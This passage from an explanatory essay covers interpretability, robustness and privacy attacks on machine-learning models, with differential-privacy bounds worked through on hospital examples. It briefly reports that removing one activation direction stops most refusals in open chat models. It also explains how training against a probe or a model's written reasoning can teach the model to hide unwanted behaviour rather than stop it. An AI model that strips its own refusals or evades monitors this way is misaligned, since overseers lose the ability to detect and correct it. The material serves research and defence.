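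When a network had to distinguish two classes, adversarial training increased its effective number of features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Networks apparently become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping some when they don't.

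This may not contradict Gorton and Lewis's results. Their ResNet-18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which takes up far more of the network's capacity than ten classes do, so the pattern Bereska and colleagues found would predict a reduction there. The measure Bereska and colleagues used also counts features but doesn't show how much harm their overlaps do, and a network could store more features in a safer arrangement. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that more superposition means more vulnerability. It leaves open whether harmful interference is a major cause of vulnerability, and Bereska and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

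### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Understanding a mechanism can reveal a weakness before anyone finds it by trial and error. The best example is the circuit for nested lists in the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. The circuit determines whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two.

The circuit has only seven nodes and four connections. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and an attention head then checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average also depends on the length of the text, so the circuit can get the depth of nesting wrong. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

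| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the sparse model. The error on long lists also appeared in dense models, whose circuits nobody had traced, but the paper reports the error from the stray bracket only in the sparse model.

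Although the sparse model was easy to interpret, it still made the mistakes. By interpreting it, the researchers learned where it would fail, but someone would still have to fix it, for example by training it on longer lists.

### Who gains from knowing how a model works

An attacker could use such knowledge too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists malicious exploitation among the risks of this research. In one example from 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations, and that removing it stopped most refusals.

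Whether interpretability helps defenders or attackers more probably depends on who holds the model's weights. If only the developer has them, the developer can trace circuits, run linear probes on every conversation and retrain the model, while outsiders can only send inputs. This advantage can shrink, as the bracket circuit shows, because an attacker could study a small open model and try the same attack on a closed one. If the weights are public, both sides can study them, but the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

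Understanding a model may also help attackers less than expected. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, standard attacks came close to the best possible change using gradients alone. Defenders have more to gain from an explanation because they need to know which other inputs will cause the same failure.

### Unstable and manipulated explanations

Explanations can also lack robustness. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that tiny changes to an image can greatly change the map of which pixels mattered without changing the classifier's answer. A doctor could see the correct diagnosis next to a map that highlights the wrong part of the lung.

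A robust model's explanations can also change sharply when its input changes slightly. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two measurements, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The output never changes by more than the larger of the changes to the two measurements, so it is stable. At $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.49$, the gradient attributes the output entirely to $x_1$. If $x_2$ rises by 0.02, the output rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to $x_2$. Adversarial training limits changes in the output but doesn't guarantee that the explanation will be stable.

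A model's developer can also manipulate its explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use to explain a decision look unlike real data. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognises these inputs and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model decides on the real applicants. The explanation would then show no sign of discrimination. The tools are most vulnerable when an auditor has only black-box access, because an auditor who can inspect the whole system has a better chance of finding the code that switches between the two models.

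### Training against a readable signal

A developer who can detect unwanted behaviour will want to train it away. Suppose some readable signal, such as a probe's output or the model's written reasoning, reveals the behaviour, and training penalises the model whenever the signal appears. The penalty falls whether the model stops the behaviour or continues it without producing the signal, so the signal's absence may no longer mean that the model behaves well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

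The same thing can happen without a direct penalty if a developer keeps retraining and releases the first model that passes the check. Developers can reduce this risk by using some signals only for testing, but they then give up one way of correcting the behaviour those signals reveal.

### Which links are causal

Adversarial training causes image networks to have more recognisable gradients, which researchers can test by changing the training method and comparing the results. It also raises or lowers the amount of superposition, depending on the task and the size of the network. Superposition causes vulnerability in toy networks, where researchers controlled it directly and saw vulnerability follow. In full-sized networks, the evidence for that link is still a correlation based on indirect measures. Some techniques that make image networks more interpretable, such as training them to have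 recognisable gradients, also make them more robust. But an interpretable model isn't always robust, as the bracket circuit shows.

Bereska and colleagues propose a more direct test by building networks whose structure restricts superposition and measuring how well they resist attacks. Weight-sparse models are one candidate, but a fair comparison needs a dense model of equal capability, and the sparse model takes far more computing.

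## Why explanations can reveal private data

An explanation contains information beyond the model's answer, and some of it may concern other people. The hospital might give an explanation to a patient, to an auditor who checks the model for bias, or to the public. What it reveals could harm the people whose records trained the model, the patient whose diagnosis it covers, or the developer, who may want to keep the model secret. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They found that the term "black-box" often hides differences in what services disclose, since a service can keep its parameters secret and still release very revealing explanations.

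The patient's own data are at risk when someone else gets hold of the explanation. Suppose a model computes a risk score as a weighted sum of its inputs, and SHAP reports how far each input moved the score from the average. For input $i$, with weight $w_i$ and average value $\bar x_i$, the reported value is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, so

$$x_i = \bar x_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

If an explanation attributes 0.4 points of a patient's score to age, and the weight is 0.02 per year, the patient is 20 years older than average. If the average age is 50, the patient is 70. According to Oksuz and colleagues, other researchers have approximately recovered people's inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Differential privacy in training doesn't prevent this, because explanations can reveal the inputs of people who weren't in the training data.

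### Membership inference from gradients

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker can use a model's explanation to tell if a record was in the training data. The attacker submits the record, receives a number for each feature's influence on the prediction and calculates the variance of those numbers. Low variance suggests that the record was in the training data.

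Training makes a model confident about the records it has seen. If a model turns a score $w \cdot x$ into a probability $p$ with the S-shaped logistic curve, the gradient of $p$ with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)w$. This is $0.0099w$ at $p = 0.99$ and $0.21w$ at $p = 0.7$, about 21 times as large. A small gradient therefore indicates that the model is confident about a record, which is weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

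Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gradient attack beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
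| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The models for the last two datasets had hardly overfitted, so an attacker had little to exploit. The image models had overfitted badly, but gradients vary so much from one photograph to another that a single threshold could not separate training images from the rest. Other explanation methods that pass a signal backwards through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, gave similar or somewhat weaker results.

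Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, overcame the problem with images by comparing different models' explanations of the same image. Their attacker fine-tunes many models, some with the image and some without it, and checks which group's explanations of that image are more like the target model's. In one test on CIFAR-10, this attack identified 9.3% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The older threshold attack identified about 0.1%, no better than chance. The new attack's probability of ranking a training image above an outside one ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the dataset and the type of explanation.

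Studies differ on whether an explanation reveals more than the prediction already does. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations leaked nothing extra when the attacker also knew the model's loss on the record. But in the CIFAR-10 test by Huang and colleagues, a comparable attack based on the loss identified only 5.4% of training images, so an explanation can leak more than the loss does, at least under some attacks.

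Shokri and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and LIME, two methods that query the model on altered inputs, and could not beat guessing with either. They suspected that these explanations were safe partly because they were unfaithful, since a model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. The LIME test was also weak because it used models trained on only 1,000 records, and even the gradient attack failed on Purchase with that few. In 2024, Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked both methods successfully on CIFAR-100 by altering the regions an explanation marked as important and tracking the fall in the model's confidence. A version of their attack that used no explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations accounted for only part of the improvement.

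There is little evidence on language models. Oksuz and colleagues, who searched for studies until August 2026, say that few cover text and language-model interfaces. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses a language model's attention signals to infer whether a text was in its training data, but a chatbot's users don't normally receive those signals. The results for images and tables don't show how much a chatbot's explanations would leak.

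### Explanations that show training records

Some tools explain a prediction by listing the training records that most influenced it. They measure the influence of record $x$ on the prediction for $y$ as the change in loss when the developer retrains without $x$:

$$I_y(x) = L(y;\ \text{trained without } x) - L(y;\ \text{trained on everything})$$

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a prediction. A record often has a large influence on its own prediction, so someone who submits Anna's record may get it back as the explanation, which proves that she was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues measured how often this happened with simple models trained on about 2,000 records.

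| Dataset | Top record shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Adult | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Unusual records were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the Hospital data, and 61% of them appeared as the top explanation of their own prediction. That is only about four children per training set. One exception was people under 20 in the Adult data, who were almost never revealed, probably because nearly all of them had low incomes and the model could learn that without relying on any single record.

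An attacker can also collect records they don't already have. Shokri and colleagues chose each new query so that records already seen would have no influence on it, which forced the tool to show others. They obtained 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish records but only 4 to 5% of the Hospital and Adult records, which have far fewer features. Submitting each revealed record as the next query worked better for those two datasets.

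### Copying the model

Gradient explanations can also reveal the model itself. If a model computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, its gradient is $w$, so one explanation reveals every weight and the accompanying prediction reveals $b$. A network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero, is linear within each region of its inputs. Its gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off, and the change reveals that unit's weights.

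Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can recover such a network with $h$ units and $d$ inputs from about $h \log h$ gradients. An attacker who sees only labels needs at least about $hd$ queries. For 100 units and 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants, these formulas give about 460 gradients and a million labels. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

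Larger networks are harder to copy. In another study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, copying a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without. Counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, can reveal just as much about simple models because they show where the decision boundary lies. Researchers have used them to reconstruct decision trees exactly.

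A copied model lets an attacker prepare further attacks on their own computer. Differential privacy doesn't stop the copying, because it protects training records and not the function the model learned from them.

### How differential privacy limits attribution

Attribution to a training record is strong if removing the record would make the answer much less likely. Differential privacy limits exactly this effect. Let $p_D(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model trained on dataset $D$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, averaged over the randomness of training, and let $D^{-i}$ be the dataset without record $i$. If delta is zero, the definition applies in both directions:

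$$e^{-\varepsilon}\,p_{D^{-i}}(y \mid x) \;\le\; p_D(y \mid x) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,p_{D^{-i}}(y \mid x)$$

Taking logarithms gives the attribution bound:

$$\big|\log p_D(y \mid x) - \log p_{D^{-i}}(y \mid x)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Suppose the model gives a certain answer with a probability of 1%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, removing any one record leaves that probability at 0.90% or more, so no record can account for more than about a tenth of it. With $\varepsilon = 2$, removing one record could lower the probability to 0.14%, so that record could account for 86% of the original 1%. The theorem therefore rules out strong attribution only when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 2$, strong attribution is possible but not guaranteed.

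The bound applies to a whole answer, so at $\varepsilon = 2$, removing a record can lower the log-probability of a 100-token passage by at most 2 in total, or 0.02 per token on average. It applies to probabilities averaged over training runs. Two individual models may differ by more because each contains its own random noise, but a difference caused by noise is a poor basis for attributing an answer to a document.

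If delta is above zero, the lower limit becomes

$$p_{D^{-i}}(y \mid x) \;\ge\; e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_D(y \mid x) - \delta\big)$$

A $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$ makes practically no difference for an answer with a probability of 1%. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, which is so far below $\delta$ that the theorem no longer limits the change in its log-probability. The theorem still limits attribution for a passage that the model reproduces almost every time.

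For a group of $k$ records, the limit on the log-probability is $k\varepsilon$, and at most $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}$ of the answer's probability depends on them. The table leaves out delta, which also grows with group size.

| Epsilon | Records removed | Largest change in log-probability | Largest share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
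| 2 | 1 | 2 | 86% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | over 99.9% |

A private model's outputs can still be attributed to broad sources. The model may depend heavily on a million medical articles taken together even though no single article matters. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) makes a similar point about attackers, who can still learn patterns in the data as a whole from a model that protects each record.

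How broad a source must be depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee protects all of a patient's scans together, attribution to that patient is limited too. An email concerns both its sender and its recipients, and *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies guarantees that protect everyone connected to such a record. The definition of a neighbouring dataset also matters. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) note that most software calculates epsilon for adding or removing a record, as this derivation does. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so the limit for replacement can be twice as large.

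The link between influence and privacy holds for individual records as well. *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017) gives each record its own epsilon, which is low when the record has little influence on the model's predictions. When a computation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its result, *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) states the relation as

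$$\varepsilon_i \;\le\; \frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the change in the result, before noise, when record $i$ is removed. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a typical scan that changes the result by 0.0001 has an epsilon of at most 0.05, and an unusual one that changes it by 0.002 has a limit of 0.97. The records that are easiest to trace have the weakest guarantee.

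### Models that trace answers to documents

Some developers advertise the ability to trace a model's output to its training data. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of its interpretable language model, says that any token can be traced to the training data. The demonstration it describes shows how the concepts in a piece of text are distributed across sources such as ArXiv and Wikipedia. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that users can retrieve similar training data.

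Neither feature necessarily measures what would happen if a document were missing. A document can resemble an answer without having influenced it, and a retrieval tool would find that document just as easily if the model had been trained with a very small epsilon. The tool would then display a private document that the model had not exposed. A company that trained on confidential records therefore can't promise both a small epsilon and strong causal attribution to single documents, and showing similar documents instead doesn't resolve the conflict.

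Showing training documents to explain a model's answer reveals no secret if the documents are already public. OLMoTrace, a tool released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between a model's answers and its open training data, though a match doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer.

A publisher that licenses its archive may want the model to credit particular articles, and *SHAPr* (2021) describes data marketplaces that set prices by each record's estimated influence. For an archive like this, differential privacy with a small epsilon would remove much of the signal that such payments depend on, without protecting a secret. But people described in licensed data, such as patients in medical records, may still need protection, because a licence covers only the right to use the data.

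If pretraining is public and fine-tuning is private, strong attribution would still be possible for the public documents, and the bound would apply only to the confidential ones.

### What the remedies cost

If a model is trained with differential privacy, its guarantee also covers any explanation computed only from the model, because further calculation can't reveal more about a record than the model already does. The guarantee doesn't cover explanations that list training records, because producing them requires going back to the data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned image models with epsilons from 0.5 to 8, which reduced their attacks to roughly the level of guessing, though the attacks still had slight success on CIFAR-10 at the higher epsilons. They report that the models stayed accurate, but they did not measure the quality of the explanations. In experiments by Liu, Wu and colleagues,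 DP-SGD could substantially reduce both accuracy and explanation quality. Huang and colleagues started from pretrained models, which may explain some of the difference.

**Private explanations.** The explainer can instead add noise when it uses private records. Each explanation weakens the overall privacy guarantee. If the epsilons are simply added, 100 explanations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined epsilon of 10, so a hospital with thousands of patients would need very noisy explanations or a method that reuses earlier results. *Explanations Leak* (2026) tested counterfactuals for a model trained on brain recordings. Access to the counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the system less useful.

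**Noise without a guarantee.** *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the settings of 15 explanation methods or limited, masked and blurred their results. Leakage fell by 46.5 to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their utility on average. Utility here means stability when the input changes slightly, so a useless explanation that was the same for every patient would get a perfect score. The attack was also unusual, because the attacker trained on part of the target's real training data, took its examples of outside records from a different distribution and kept the best of 20 attempts. The changes weakened this attack, but a different one might get around them.

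The hospital can give explanations only to auditors. They receive the full explanation, so the audit loses no quality, but the patient gets no explanation. An outsider can still run LIME on the model's ordinary predictions, and the hospital has to protect the auditor's reports as sensitive files.

**Aggregate explanations.** The hospital could publish the average influence of each feature over 10,000 patients. These averages can show whether a model relies too much on age, but not why it rejected Anna for a treatment. If each patient's values are limited to a fixed range, each patient has little effect on the averages, so a little noise is enough for differential privacy. Without noise, aggregate explanations don't have this protection. Naretto and colleagues found that a simple model built to explain a complex model as a whole can leak more about who was in the training data than the complex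 model does.

### Finding and removing memorised data

Interpretability can also help privacy by showing where a model stores a record. Chang, Thomason and Jia tested five methods for this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023). In one test, they planted new information in a small set of a language model's weights and checked whether each method found them. In the other, they switched off the neurons each method identified and measured how much of a memorised passage the model forgot. All five methods could find the right place to some extent. But even the successful ones picked out neurons that also helped to store other passages, so switching them off would delete more than the target passage.

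Finding the right neurons is also easier when the developer already knows which passage to look for. A hospital can test a model for passages from its own records, but nobody has a list of every private fact on the web. An attacker who has the model's weights could use the same tools.

Removing private information from a model is less reliable than detecting it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal used leading editing methods to delete facts from models such as GPT-J. They then recovered the deleted information 38% of the time by rephrasing the questions and reading candidate answers from the model's intermediate layers.

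A developer can also try to weaken memorisation in general. Researchers at the company Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by removing components of the weights that are used mostly for individual examples. The edited models reproduced much less training text and kept their general logical reasoning, but became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Some useful abilities apparently rely on the same components as memorised text.

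Retraining without a record removes its influence, but it can expose somebody else. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues removed the training records most vulnerable to membership inference and trained again, and other records that had been safe became vulnerable. If Anna's scan is the most unusual in the collection, deleting it may leave the next most unusual patient as the easiest to identify.

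## Robustness and privacy: why the answer depends on the attack

Robustness and privacy both require that small changes in the data have little effect on the result, but they don't always concern the same data. Differential privacy limits how much changing one training record can affect the model. Poisoning robustness also concerns changes to training records, so a method that provides one often helps with the other. Evasion robustness concerns changes to an input after training. Adversarial training, the usual way to achieve it, can make a model reveal more about its training records.

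### A median that resists fraud but isn't private

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the typical bill for an operation. It has 1,001 bills, rounded to the nearest £100, and none can exceed £1 million. The median is £5,000. 21 patients paid this, 490 paid less and 490 paid more. At each nearby amount (£4,900, £5,100 and so on), there are 20 patients. A fraudster who replaces 50 of the bills with false ones for £1 million raises the mean by about £50,000, but can't raise the median above £5,200.

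The exact median is still not private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness doesn't automatically bring privacy. First, robustness guarantees assume that the genuine data follow some reasonable distribution, while a privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset. If 501 patients had paid nothing and 500 had paid £1 million, changing one bill could move the median from zero to £1 million. Second, privacy must also protect typical records, which robustness doesn't require a method to ignore. For example, the median of an odd number of bills is always some patient's actual bill.

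### Making the median private

In 2009, Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei observed that private algorithms are automatically robust to some extent, and wrote that robust estimators (procedures for estimating a quantity from data) "present an excellent starting point" for private ones. Their method for converting robust estimators into private ones, propose-test-release, privately checks whether a dataset is stable enough before publishing a noisy answer. According to *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023), the method's error is larger than necessary by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$.

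A better method counts how many records someone would have to change to make the ordinary median equal each possible answer $t$. If that number is $\text{len}(t)$, the computer picks an answer at random with

$$\Pr[t] \propto e^{-\varepsilon\,\text{len}(t)/2}$$

In the hospital's data, 511 bills are below £5,100. For £5,100 to be the median, at most 500 can be below it, so at least 11 bills must change. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probabilities are as follows.

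| Published answer | Bills that must change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0 | 35% |
| £4,900 or £5,100 | 11 | 20% each |
| £4,800 or £5,200 | 31 | 7.5% each |
| £4,700 or £5,300 | 51 | 2.8% each |

The published figure is within £200 of the true median 91% of the time. It is private because changing one patient's bill changes each count by at most 1. Each answer's weight and the sum of all the weights then change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ each, so the probability of publishing any given answer changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

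A private mean would be useless here. One bill can change the mean by almost £1,000, so the hospital would have to add noise on the scale of £10,000, twice the typical bill.

The method needs some limit on the possible answers. Any answer above the highest bill requires 501 changes, so the roughly 10,000 such answers up to £1 million have a combined probability of less than one in ten million. Without a limit, there would be infinitely many such answers, and their weights would add up to infinity. *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2012) pointed out that a very large or unbounded range causes problems even for robust estimators.

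### From robust estimates to private ones and back

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi and colleagues independently proved that this method can turn any sufficiently robust estimator into a private one. Let $\alpha(\eta)$ be the estimator's largest error when an attacker has corrupted a share $\eta$ of the $n$ records, and let $\alpha(\eta_0)$ be the error the hospital is willing to accept. An answer that is far from the truth requires many changed records, so its weight is tiny. But when the answer consists of $D$ numbers, there are far more bad answers than good ones, by a factor of up to about $(2\alpha(\eta)/\alpha(\eta_0))^D$. The tiny weights win if, leaving out constants and smaller terms,

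$$n \;\ge\; \frac{D\,\ln\big(2\alpha(\eta)/\alpha(\eta_0)\big)}{\eta\,\varepsilon} \qquad \text{for every } \eta \ge \eta_0$$

A more robust estimator has a smaller $\alpha(\eta)$ and therefore needs fewer records to become private.

For the average of $d$ measurements that follow a normal distribution with variance 1, Hopkins and colleagues obtain a requirement of roughly

$$n \approx \frac{d}{\alpha^2} + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon} + \frac{d\ln R}{\varepsilon}$$

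where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error and $R$ limits how far the true average can be from zero. The first term is the cost of ordinary estimation, and the other two are the price of privacy. With 100 measurements, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $R = 1{,}000$, the formula gives 10,000 records without privacy, about 11,700 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 26,900 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Constants would change these totals, but more data clearly pays for the privacy.

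The conversion also works in reverse, because group privacy limits what a few corrupted records can do to a private estimate. Asi and colleagues proved that when the answer is a single number, the smallest possible error with privacy $\varepsilon$ is essentially the same as the smallest possible error when an attacker corrupts a share of about

$$\frac{\ln n}{n\varepsilon}$$

of the records. With 10,000 records, this is about 9 records at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 92 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, again ignoring constants. The equivalence becomes looser as the answer includes more numbers. Researchers in robust statistics often want to tolerate a fixed share, such as 5%, which would be 500 records here. Georgiev and Hopkins showed in 2022 that private algorithms can achieve this too, if their probability of failure is extremely small.

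These theorems give little indication of how much computing is required. It's easy to count the changes needed to move a median, but nobody knows a fast general method for many quantities at once. Hopkins and colleagues found reasonably fast algorithms for the averages and correlations of normally distributed data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to properties of the dataset itself, such as the median of these particular 1,001 bills. The approach is still far from working for neural networks. A developer would need a training method with a proven limit on its error under poisoning, and a way to calculate how many records would have to change to produce each possible set of weights.

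### What k poisoned records can do

Differential privacy gives a direct guarantee against poisoning that also applies to neural networks. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measured an attack by a cost $J$ that the attacker wants to reduce. For a backdoor, this could be the share of marked pneumonia scans that the model still diagnoses correctly, averaged over the randomness of training. If delta is zero and the attacker controls $k$ records, then

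$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}\,J_{\text{clean}}$$

This follows from group privacy. The table gives the smallest number of records with which an attacker could possibly succeed.

| Attacker's aim | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the cost | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduce it to a tenth | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Reduce it to a hundredth | 47 | 5 | 1 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the training set, so at the same epsilon the guarantee is no better for a million scans than for a thousand. If an attacker adds 300 marked scans at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower limit is $e^{-30}$, which rules out practically nothing. A positive delta weakens the guarantee further. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a cost that starts at its maximum of 1, the theorem no longer excludes complete success once the attacker controls 93 records. Even if the guarantee covers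 each patient, an attacker who can register under 93 false names reaches the same threshold.

Ma and colleagues attacked two simple kinds of private model and succeeded when they could poison enough records, but their attacks had less effect than the theorem allows. Either the models are better protected than the theorem guarantees, or better attacks exist.

### Adversarial training can expose training records

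Differential privacy in training does not protect a model against altered inputs. A private model can still mistake an altered scan for a healthy one, and the usual defence against such errors can harm privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, used membership inference to test six defences against altered images. In one attack, they altered an image within the limit on pixel changes used in training, and guessed that the original was a training image if the model stayed confident in the right label.

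The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack budget is in units of 1/255 of the full pixel range.

| Attack budget in training | Ordinary test accuracy | Training images, under attack | Test images, under attack | Best membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2 steps | 93.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
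| 4 steps | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8 steps | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training at the largest budget raised the attacker's advantage over guessing from 7.4 to 25.7 percentage points, a 3.5-fold increase. The largest increase in the study was 4.5-fold, for a face-recognition model with a certified defence. Outside images, the advantage roughly doubled for a model that recognised people's activities from smartphone sensors.

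Song and colleagues attribute this partly to the overfitting in robustness that Schmidt and colleagues had found. If a model resists attacks mainly on its training images, an attacker can use that difference to identify them. The robust model also depends more on each training image than an ordinary model does. When the researchers removed 60 training images in six batches and retrained, the robust model's confidence on the missing images fell further than the ordinary model's. Membership inference became steadily more accurate as they applied adversarial training to a larger share of the images.

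The explanation correctly predicts some exceptions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, three certified defences reduced membership inference from 57.1% to between 50.6% and 52.7%. These models fitted even their training images poorly, so they leaked little about which images they were trained on. (The paper's conclusion that all six defences increase the risk does not account for this result.) When the researchers used one of these defences on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a small network could fit closely, membership inference rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

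Song and colleagues also added a penalty that makes the network treat altered and unaltered images more alike. This is their result for Fashion-MNIST.

| Training method | Ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Adversarial with penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

The last model is far more robust than the ordinary one and leaks less, but its accuracy is about five points lower. Robustness therefore doesn't always require a loss of privacy. On the face images, the same penalty helped less, and the attacker's advantage was still more than twice what it was against the ordinary model.

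Later work supports this mixed picture. Jamie Hayes reported in 2020 that robust models overfit more than ordinary ones in some settings and less in others, depending partly on the amount of training data. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) warned that tests based on average attack accuracy can severely underestimate the risk to particular records, so Song and colleagues' figures may be too low for the most exposed people. None of these experiments involved a language model, and the results could well be different for one. Developers often train language models to resist jailbreaks on artificial conversations, so a model that memorised them would expose few real people. The risk would be greater if they used real users' conversations.

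### Differential privacy for pixels

The mathematics of differential privacy can also protect against altered inputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat one image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise near the start of the network and averages the network's scores over many runs. A small change to the image can then change each average score only slightly. If $\bar p_k$ is the average score for diagnosis $k$, no change within the budget can alter the result as long as

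$$\bar p_k \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i \ne k}\bar p_i + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Suppose the average scores are 0.92 for pneumonia and 0.08 for healthy. With the paper's settings of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an attacker can lower the pneumonia score to no less than $(0.92 - 0.05)/e \approx 0.32$ and raise the healthy score to no more than $0.08e + 0.05 \approx 0.27$, so the diagnosis stays the same. With scores of 0.88 and 0.12, the limits would overlap and the hospital would get no certificate. A certificate at $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore requires a very confident network, and even a score of 0.90 would fall just short.

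Lecuyer and colleagues designed networks to withstand changes with a total length of 0.1. Their method averages over noise, as randomised smoothing does, and measures length in the same way. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3% on ImageNet and from 95.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10. Training took only about 1.5% longer, but a certified prediction needed about 300 runs of the network and took 42 times as long as an ordinary one. The guarantee also covers only small changes. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image reaches the limit by shifting each value by 0.0018, less than half of one brightness step.

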